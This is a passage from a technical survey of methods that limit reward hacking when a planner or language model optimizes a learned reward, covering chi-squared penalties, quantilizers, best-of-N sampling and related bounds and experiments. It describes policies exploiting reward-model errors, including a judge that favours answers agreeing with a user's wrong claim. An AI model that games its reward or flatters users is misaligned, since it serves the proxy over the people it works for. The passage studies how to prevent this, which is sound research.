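Suppose the designer knows only that the error spread is at most σ. The gain that the planner can guarantee is then its learned gain minus σ · √χ². Giving a proposal slightly more weight increases the first term in proportion to its score r and the second in proportion to σ(w − 1)/√χ². At the best weights, the difference between these two rates is the same for every proposal that the planner uses. Solving for w gives

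w = max(0, (r − c)/λ), with λ · √χ² = σ

where c makes the weights average 1. Weights rise in a straight line above c, and proposals that score below c get none. The planner can find the right temperature by adjusting λ until its own weights satisfy the second equation. For a fixed λ, these weights also maximize the average score minus (λ/2) · χ².

The linear form limits how much probability one high score can add. If m is the average score, the density ratio at score r is at most 1 + (r − m)/λ, compared with exp((r − m)/η) under a KL penalty.

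Sometimes the best rule is not to search. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the learned gain is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores, so no weighting can guarantee a gain if the error spread is at least as large as that standard deviation. A reward model's units are arbitrary, so Bakshi and Bose rescale the true returns to match the scores as closely as possible. A gain can then be guaranteed exactly when learned and true returns are positively correlated across the proposals.

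Hard search with exponential weights guarantees less as the number of proposals N grows. It puts all its weight on one proposal, so √χ² is √(N − 1). If the scores are normally distributed, the top one exceeds the average by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations in expectation, which grows much more slowly than √(N − 1). If the error spread is half the spread of the scores, the guaranteed gain is at best about −4.7 standard deviations with 256 proposals and about −46 with 10,000. The chi-squared rule's guarantee is never negative, because the rule can always use equal weights.

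The same weights appeared earlier in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, where Wang, So and colleagues (2021) derived a family of planning rules. The rule at one end of the family uses exponential weights, and the rule at the other gives equal weight to every plan above a threshold. The equal-weight rule is a quantilizer over the proposals, and the chi-squared rule lies between the two. Wang and colleagues wanted to make costs lower and less variable, and they assumed the cost function was correct.

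### The 1,000 actions with a chi-squared penalty

With λ = 0.045, the amounts by which the scores exceed c must add up to 1,000 · 0.045 = 45. If the harmful action's corrupted score is 1, c is about 0.70. The harmful action's density ratio is then 0.30/0.045, or 6.7, and its probability is about 0.7%. The table compares this rule with a KL penalty that earns the same mean true reward and a quantilizer with the same risk.

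| Rule | Probability of the harmful action, score 1 | Probability of the harmful action, score 2 | Mean true reward, score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, η = 0.1 | 1.0% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 0.045 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.15 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.92 |

The harmful action takes all the probability only if its score reaches about 46. Its density ratio would have to be 1,000, which requires a score 45 above c, and c would have to be at least 0.999 to exclude every harmless action.

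A λ of 0.045 is more cautious than this error requires. A designer who knew that the error spread was 0.0316 would choose a λ of about 0.011. The harmful action would then have a probability of 1.3%, and the mean true reward would be 0.94. That is 0.44 more than under the base policy, and the rule guarantees 0.36 of this gain. The quantilizer does better in the table because the chi-squared rule is optimal against the worst error with a given spread, and a single overrated action is usually not the worst error.

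### Harder search with learned scores

Bakshi and Bose ran their main experiments on five simulated tasks. Two involve walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and three involve a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. Crowd workers had labeled 2,000 pairs of clips for each walking robot, and their choices agreed with the true ranking 73% of the time for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. A program with deliberate random errors labeled most of the arm's clips, with 86% to 88% agreement. Bakshi and Bose also labeled some drawer and plate clips themselves without knowing the true returns, and they agreed with the true ranking about 97% of the time on the pairs they felt able to decide.

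The planner had access to the true simulator, so errors in predicting motion could not explain its failures. The table shows average true returns, mostly over 10 or 20 runs. Gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search λ = 0.01. The calibrated rule is a version of the chi-squared rule that estimates the error spread from 100 extra comparisons.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
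|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Calibrated chi-squared rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

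Hard search with a learned reward did worse than the cloned policy in every column. The largest loss, 76%, came with the human drawer labels. Hard search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10. Return dropped on Hopper even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell over later than that.

The reward model trained on human drawer labels had the highest accuracy of all on comparisons held back from training, 0.97, but the drawer never opened when the planner used it. The failure came from the 55 of the 300 pairs that the labeler couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose trained a model on only the other 245 pairs, all in the correct order, the drawer still never opened. When they kept all 300 in the correct order, or dropped 55 pairs at random instead, it opened in 6 of 10 runs. The proposals are small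 variations on one plan, so the planner depends on close comparisons that people find hard.

A better check is how well the learned score ranks the planner's own proposals. The model trained on 500 program labels for the drawer was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but the correlation between learned and true returns across the proposals was only 0.07.

More labels helped on some tasks. With 2,000 program labels, hard search scored 948 on the drawer task, more than the cloned policy, but only 319 on the plate task. On the window task, search helped regardless of how many labels the model had. Choosing better clips to label also helped. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from the planner's own attempts, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five reward models raised the score to 975.

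Chi-squared weights alone had little effect at a fixed low temperature. Bakshi and Bose found that exponential and chi-squared weights gave similar true returns when the planner moved equally far from its proposals. Temperature therefore matters more than the shape of the weights.

### Calibrating the temperature

The error spread is unknown on a real robot. Disagreement among reward models estimates it poorly, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes. In these tests, the disagreement underestimated the spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

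Under the calibrated rule, an evaluator instead ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the reward model orders a fraction f of the pairs the same way, the estimated correlation is sin(π(f − 1/2)), a formula that holds for normally distributed returns. At f = 0.75, the correlation is 0.71, so the error spread is √(1 − 0.71²) ≈ 0.71 times the spread of the scores, and the planner sets λ to match. If f is 0.5 or less, the planner doesn't search.

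In the main tests, the evaluator ranked pairs by their true returns. The rule then kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer with program labels and 86% on the plate, and it succeeded in every run. With the human drawer labels, the rule led to no search. In the window task, where search helps, the rule's caution reduced reward.

People were less reliable evaluators. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule overestimated the model's accuracy, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in all 10. Calibration by the same labeler cannot detect a bias that the labeler has passed on to the reward model, because the rule counts their agreement on the same mistake as accuracy. Independent mistakes by the evaluator only make the rule restrict the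 search more.

Part of the problem was that both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, leaving mostly easy pairs for measuring agreement. Correcting for ties raised the first person's result to 10 of 10 runs. The correction doesn't remove shared bias in the pairs the person decides.

### Executing an average instead of a random draw

MPPI executes the weighted average of its proposals, whereas a quantilizer samples one of them. The chi-squared bound covers the expected return of a random draw. It may not hold for the average, which can be worse than every plan that went into it. For example, if half the weight is on plans that pass an obstacle on the left and half on plans that pass it on the right, the average plan goes straight into the obstacle.

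Bakshi and Bose prove that averaging loses little when the return varies smoothly and the weighted plans are close together. In their tests, averaging lowered the return by at most 0.05 standard deviations, except in the window task, where the loss was 0.15. Drawing one plan at random did worse than averaging on HalfCheetah and the drawer task, because averaging also cancels some of the noise in the proposals. Since the planner averages plans instead of drawing one, its randomness comes only from the noisy copies, and its weights do not limit how likely it is to execute a particular action.

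The guarantee also covers only one choice among proposals, not a whole sequence of them. When given the true error spread, the rule lost no return from that choice in any of the 2,042 situations tested. Standard hard search lost 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations in its worst situation, depending on the task.

### Correlated proxies

The idea of using the chi-squared divergence against reward errors predates this work on planning. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned reward has a correlation ρ > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy encounters. If the new policy stays within those situations and actions, then

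true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · (learned gain/σ_learned − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Here σ_true and σ_learned are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² compares how much time the two policies spend taking each action in each situation. The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, then subtracting ρ times the true reward from the learned one. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ², and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much the new policy can exploit it.

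For √χ² = 1, the learned gain is at most one standard deviation. If it reaches that maximum, the true gain is at least 0.5 standard deviations when ρ = 0.8, but the guarantee falls to 0.15 when ρ = 0.3. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side of the bound positive, so the bound cannot guarantee any true gain.

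They tested the penalty in the traffic simulator and two medical simulations. In the pandemic simulation, a policy sets restrictions, and the learned reward omits their political cost. In the glucose simulation, a policy gives insulin to people with diabetes, and the learned reward weights the cost of insulin more heavily than health. The table shows the median true reward with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

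| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on time spent | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Most of the improvement on the glucose task came from penalizing changes in how much time is spent in each state, instead of changes in action probabilities. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes patients far outside the healthy range.

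These results make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because choosing its best strength required the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the learned reward. With the learned reward scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, they replace χ² in the penalty with χ² minus the square of the gain in learned reward. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true rewards. They also found that the earlier method estimated density ratios poorly and that its policies still visited situations the base policy never reached.

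*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a more basic problem with using a chi-squared penalty on softmax policies. In three of four gridworlds, no penalty strength in any run ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe policy and one that exploits the reward. In the fourth, such a strength existed in all ten runs. A penalty on distance from the base policy can't help when the good policy is about as far away as the harmful one and has a lower learned reward.

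### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They changed DPO's reward for a response with density ratio z from η · ln(z) to η · (z + ln z). The extra z adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the density ratio is then at most about 1 + R/η, compared with exp(R/η) for DPO. With R = 1 and η = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

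They prove that with n comparisons the trained policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most about

√(C · ln|Π|/n)

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The full bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with R. The data therefore only have to cover one good policy well. DPO may need data that cover every policy it could learn, because it can settle on a poorly covered one that looks good by mistake.

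The proof uses the same balance between reward and penalty as the planning rule. If the reward model's typical error is s, exploiting its errors can raise the learned reward by about s · √χ². The penalty is proportional to χ², so it eventually grows faster than this gain and keeps the net gain from errors below roughly s²/η. A KL penalty can grow too slowly to cancel the gain.

The example has four responses. The base policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The fourth, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. The comparisons often include neither rare response, so training may rank the worthless one highest. When that happens with n = 100 and η = 0.1, DPO gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time and averages 0.20, less than the base policy's 0.255. The chi-squared version gives it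 about 3% of the time and averages 0.47.

Huang and colleagues also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred that model's summaries to a baseline.

| η | Passes through the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

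The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and the difference in that row is within the variation between runs. The chi-squared version does better when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long.

Later theory supports the claim about coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that the data needed under a KL penalty must grow with the best policy's largest density ratio. Under penalties like chi-squared, this dependence disappears. But they measure success by reward minus the penalty, so a policy can do well by staying close to a mediocre base policy.

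## Best-of-N sampling from a language model

Unlike chi-squared preference optimization, best-of-N sampling does not retrain the language model. It draws N complete responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The only setting is N, and a larger N means stronger optimization.

### Why the density ratio is at most N

Best-of-N can return a response only after drawing it. Each draw produces response a with probability π0(a), so the chance that a appears at least once in N draws is at most N · π0(a). If B is the best-of-N policy, then

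B(a) ≤ N · π0(a)

Expected harm is therefore at most N times the base policy's, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The limit applies to the complete response, so the factor of N does not compound with each token. It also holds for any other rule that returns one of the N samples.

Best-of-N spreads its probability more widely than the quantilizer does. It multiplies the base policy's probability of a response by about N · u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the base policy's responses that the response outscores. With N = 100, this factor is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. For the quantilizer with q = 0.01, the factor is 100 throughout the top 1% and zero below it. Best-of-100 returns a response from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. It also stays closer to the base policy, with a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a bound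 that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* credits to Beirami and colleagues. For N = 100 this bound is 3.6, compared with a divergence of 4.6 for the quantilizer.

The table applies best-of-N to the example with 1,000 actions. Only the ranking of the actions by score matters, so the results are the same whether the harmful action's corrupted score is 1 or 2.

| N | Probability of the harmful action when corrupted | Mean true reward, corrupted | Mean true reward, correct scores |
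|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.031 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | Over 0.999 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At N = 100, best-of-N gives almost the same results as the quantilizer with q = 0.01. At N = 10, it scores 0.90, compared with 0.94 for the matching quantilizer at the same risk, because ten draws often contain nothing very good. Once N reaches 1,000, the cap no longer limits the probability of the harmful action, since 1,000 times its base probability is 1.

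Errors that many responses share are a problem at much smaller N. In the quiz experiment, the base model agreed with the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time. If a judge ranked those responses above all others, best-of-100 would return one 96% of the time.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed how far best-of-N can fall short of a better policy π*. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward under the base policy, and let R be the largest possible reward. Let C be π*'s average density ratio, which is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. If N is large enough compared with C, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

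R · C · ln(R/s)/N + √N · s

The first term covers the risk that none of the N draws is as good as what π* would produce, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term comes from errors in the reward model. The density ratio never exceeds N, so the chi-squared divergence is at most N − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for the robot planner therefore limits the average error to √N · s. In the 1,000-action example, where s is 0.032, this limit is 0.32 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 1,000, while the actual errors are 0.095 and 0.63.

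The best N balances the two terms. A larger N makes rare good responses easier to find, but it also raises the limit on how often rare bad ones can be chosen. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall at the best N is (R · C · s²)^(1/3), which is about 0.12 when R = 1, C = 16 and s = 0.01. A chi-squared penalty of the right strength achieves a shortfall of √C · s, or 0.04, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in every case. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't always match it, whatever N is.

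Their alternative separates the two effects. It samples from the chi-squared policy without retraining the model:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and compute the robot planner's linear weights, max(0, (r − c)/β), where r is the learned reward, c the cutoff and β the strength of the penalty.
2. Go through the responses one at a time and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by (R − c)/β, the largest weight possible.
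3. Return the first accepted response.

Beyond a certain point, increasing N makes the sampling more accurate but does not strengthen the optimization. In the 1,000-action example with β = 0.045 and a corrupted score of 1, the method accepts about one draw in seven and returns the harmful action about 0.7% of the time however large N becomes. The number of draws it needs is roughly proportional to R/β, whereas sampling from a KL-regularized policy in the same way can take about exp(R/η) draws, or 22,000 when R = 1 and η = 0.1.

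Huang and colleagues tested both methods on math and chemistry questions with N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change from the base model's accuracy on grade-school math. The weak reward model has 1.4 billion parameters and the strong one has 8 billion.

| Language model | Weak reward model, best-of-N | Weak, chi-squared | Strong reward model, best-of-N | Strong, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
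| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | −4.4 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N did worse than a single draw for every language model, and the chi-squared sampler prevented this loss. With the strong reward model, best-of-N did at least as well as the sampler even at this very large N, and clearly better for Mistral. The comparison gives the sampler an advantage, because the researchers chose the best β for each setting but did not tune N. They found that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performed about as well as the sampler.

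### Measuring success by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by using a different measure of success, the win rate. This is the chance that a policy's response has a higher true reward than a fresh response from the base policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error as the fraction e of pairs of base-policy responses that the model ranks in the wrong order.

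Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the reward model misorders at most a fraction N · e of the pairs that compare a best-of-N response with a base-policy response. In the 1,000-action example, e is about 0.002, so the limit at N = 100 is about 0.2, but the win rate according to the learned reward is only about 0.09 too high. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with the right N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best win rate that any method can guarantee using only samples and their scores.

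This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning response is. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 base-policy responses have true rewards spread between 0 and 0.1, and the remaining one has a true reward of 1. Compared with a policy that always returns the best ordinary response, one that always returns the exceptional response earns ten times the true reward, but its win rate is only 99.95% instead of 99.9%. The cases where Huang and colleagues show best-of-N falling short depend on rare responses like this one, which greatly affect average reward but barely affect win rate.

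The two measures agree when every answer is either right or wrong. If a policy is right with probability p and the base policy with probability p0, the win rate is 1/2 + (p − p0)/2, so raising one measure raises the other. Huang and colleagues also find that best-of-N is close to optimal in this setting with the right N. The ideal policy is the base policy restricted to correct answers. Its density ratio to the base policy is the same for every correct answer, and best-of-N works well in that case. This probably explains why their sampler rarely beat a well-tuned best-of-N on questions with a single correct answer.

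Win rate is a natural measure for chat responses, where the only evidence is usually which of two responses people prefer. But it measures harm poorly, because a response that causes a disaster counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

### A measure that connects quantilizers and privacy

The theory behind the win-rate result uses a measure of how far a policy exceeds a chosen density-ratio cap M:

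E_M(π‖π0) = Σ max(0, π(a) − M · π0(a))

*Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Nuradha, George and Hirche, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, the largest value of π(S) − M · π0(S) over all sets of actions S. The two definitions agree because this value is largest when S contains exactly the actions with density ratios above M. Any other action would add zero or a negative amount.

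At M = 10, the maximizer in the 1,000-action example has an E_M of 1 − 10 · 0.001 = 0.99. A quantilizer's density ratio never exceeds 1/q, so its E_M is zero at M = 1/q. For best-of-N, E_M is zero at M = N.

When E_M is above zero, it still gives a limit on harm. No action's probability exceeds M · π0(a) by more than its own term in the sum. If H is the greatest possible harm, multiplying by each action's harm and adding up gives

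expected harm under π ≤ M · (expected harm under π0) + H · E_M(π‖π0)

This inequality has the same form as the earlier one for differential privacy, with M in place of e^ε and E_M in place of δ. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when, for M = e^ε, E_M between its output distributions is at most δ on every pair of neighboring datasets. *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients* (2020) states this as a theorem, and *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages* (2021) credits it to Barthe and Olmedo (2013). Privacy researchers call E_M the hockey-stick divergence.

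Unlike the quantilizer's guarantee, privacy has to hold in both directions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer meets the privacy condition in one direction with ε = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and δ = 0. In the other direction, E_M is 0.99 because the quantilizer never samples from the 99% of the base distribution below its cutoff. Only the first direction matters for limiting harm relative to the base policy.

Sriraman and Block also use E_M as a penalty. They prove that the policy with the highest value of

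expected learned reward − R · E_M(π‖π0)

is the base policy restricted to its top 1/M by learned reward, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Each unit of probability above the cap costs R and can add at most R to the learned reward, so exceeding the cap never pays.

Drawing N responses and returning one at random from the best N/M approximates this policy. A response a appears N · π0(a) times on average, and each copy has at most an M/N chance of being selected, so the density ratio is at most M for any N. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, the rule picks at random from the best 100 draws. It selects the harmful action about 10% of the time, whereas best-of-10,000 would select it almost every time.

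Measured by win rate, this rule keeps best-of-N's near-optimal guarantee and doesn't get worse as N grows. For any chosen factor, Sriraman and Block also construct cases where the chi-squared sampler's shortfall in win rate is larger by that factor, even with the best β. The paper has no experiments, and a developer using the rule must still choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain more common when nobody needs protection against a large N.

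### Choosing N or softening the choice

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing N from a sample of responses with known true rewards. The method converts each response's learned reward to a percentile u, then weights the responses by N · u^(N−1) to estimate the average true reward for any N. One sample is therefore enough to find the N at which the average true reward peaks. The true rewards can come from people or from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use.

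Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. This holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises, but not in general. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. The average rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to about 0.05 near N = 45, and returns to 0.63 at N = 1,000. A developer should therefore check a wide range of N instead of stopping at the first peak.

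Rare errors are a more serious problem for this method. A sample of 500 responses from the 1,000-action example has a 61% chance of missing the harmful action. If it does, the learned reward would look perfect, and the method would recommend the largest N available.

A developer can also use soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/η), where r is the response's score. A very large η gives the base policy, and an η near zero gives ordinary best-of-N. The draws do not depend on the ratings, so the final choice is an exponential mechanism over N random options. If one rater can change any score by at most Δ, a single response from soft best-of-N is differentially private with ε = 2Δ/η. Ordinary best-of-N has no such guarantee, because a tiny change in scores can change which draw ranks first.

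Soft best-of-N also keeps the density-ratio cap of N, which a KL penalty alone does not provide. With N = 100 and η = 0.1, it picks the harmful action about 1% of the time if the corrupted score is 1 and 9.5% if the score is 2. The KL-regularized policy with the same η picks it 99.6% of the time when the score is 2.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on 60,000 responses that a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters gave to one prompt. They made the learned reward correct except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true reward. With the best η, soft best-of-N earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

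They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward rose and then fell as N increased, tuning either N or η found settings near the peak. When the small model's scores were misleading at every N, the best setting was the base policy.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this kind of calibration to a combination of several reward models.

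### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The methods so far treat two responses with the same learned reward alike, even if only one resembles the reward model's training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unfamiliar responses before choosing the best one. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike these, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the learned reward. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels.

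They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and the same 1.4-billion-parameter reward model that led best-of-N to pick wrong answers in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the network only on grade-school math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

| Selection by | Grade-school math | Harder math | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
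| Familiarity only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On grade-school math, the penalty raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points at N = 512. The gain was at most 3.3 points over the learned reward at its best N, which reached 79.3%. On the other tasks, ignoring the learned reward worked better than combining it with the penalty. The learned reward therefore made selection worse on those tasks, and the experiment is weak evidence of how the penalty would work with a better reward model.

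Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 responses. The answer also lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

What the network predicts also affects accuracy. When it predicted a random network's output instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on grade-school math at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method in the same test.

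The penalty has no general guarantee beyond best-of-N's cap of N, and Yu and colleagues prove an advantage only in a simplified linear setting. The penalty can also reject a good response for being unusual, and it misses reward model errors on responses that look ordinary, such as padded answers when the base policy often writes long ones.
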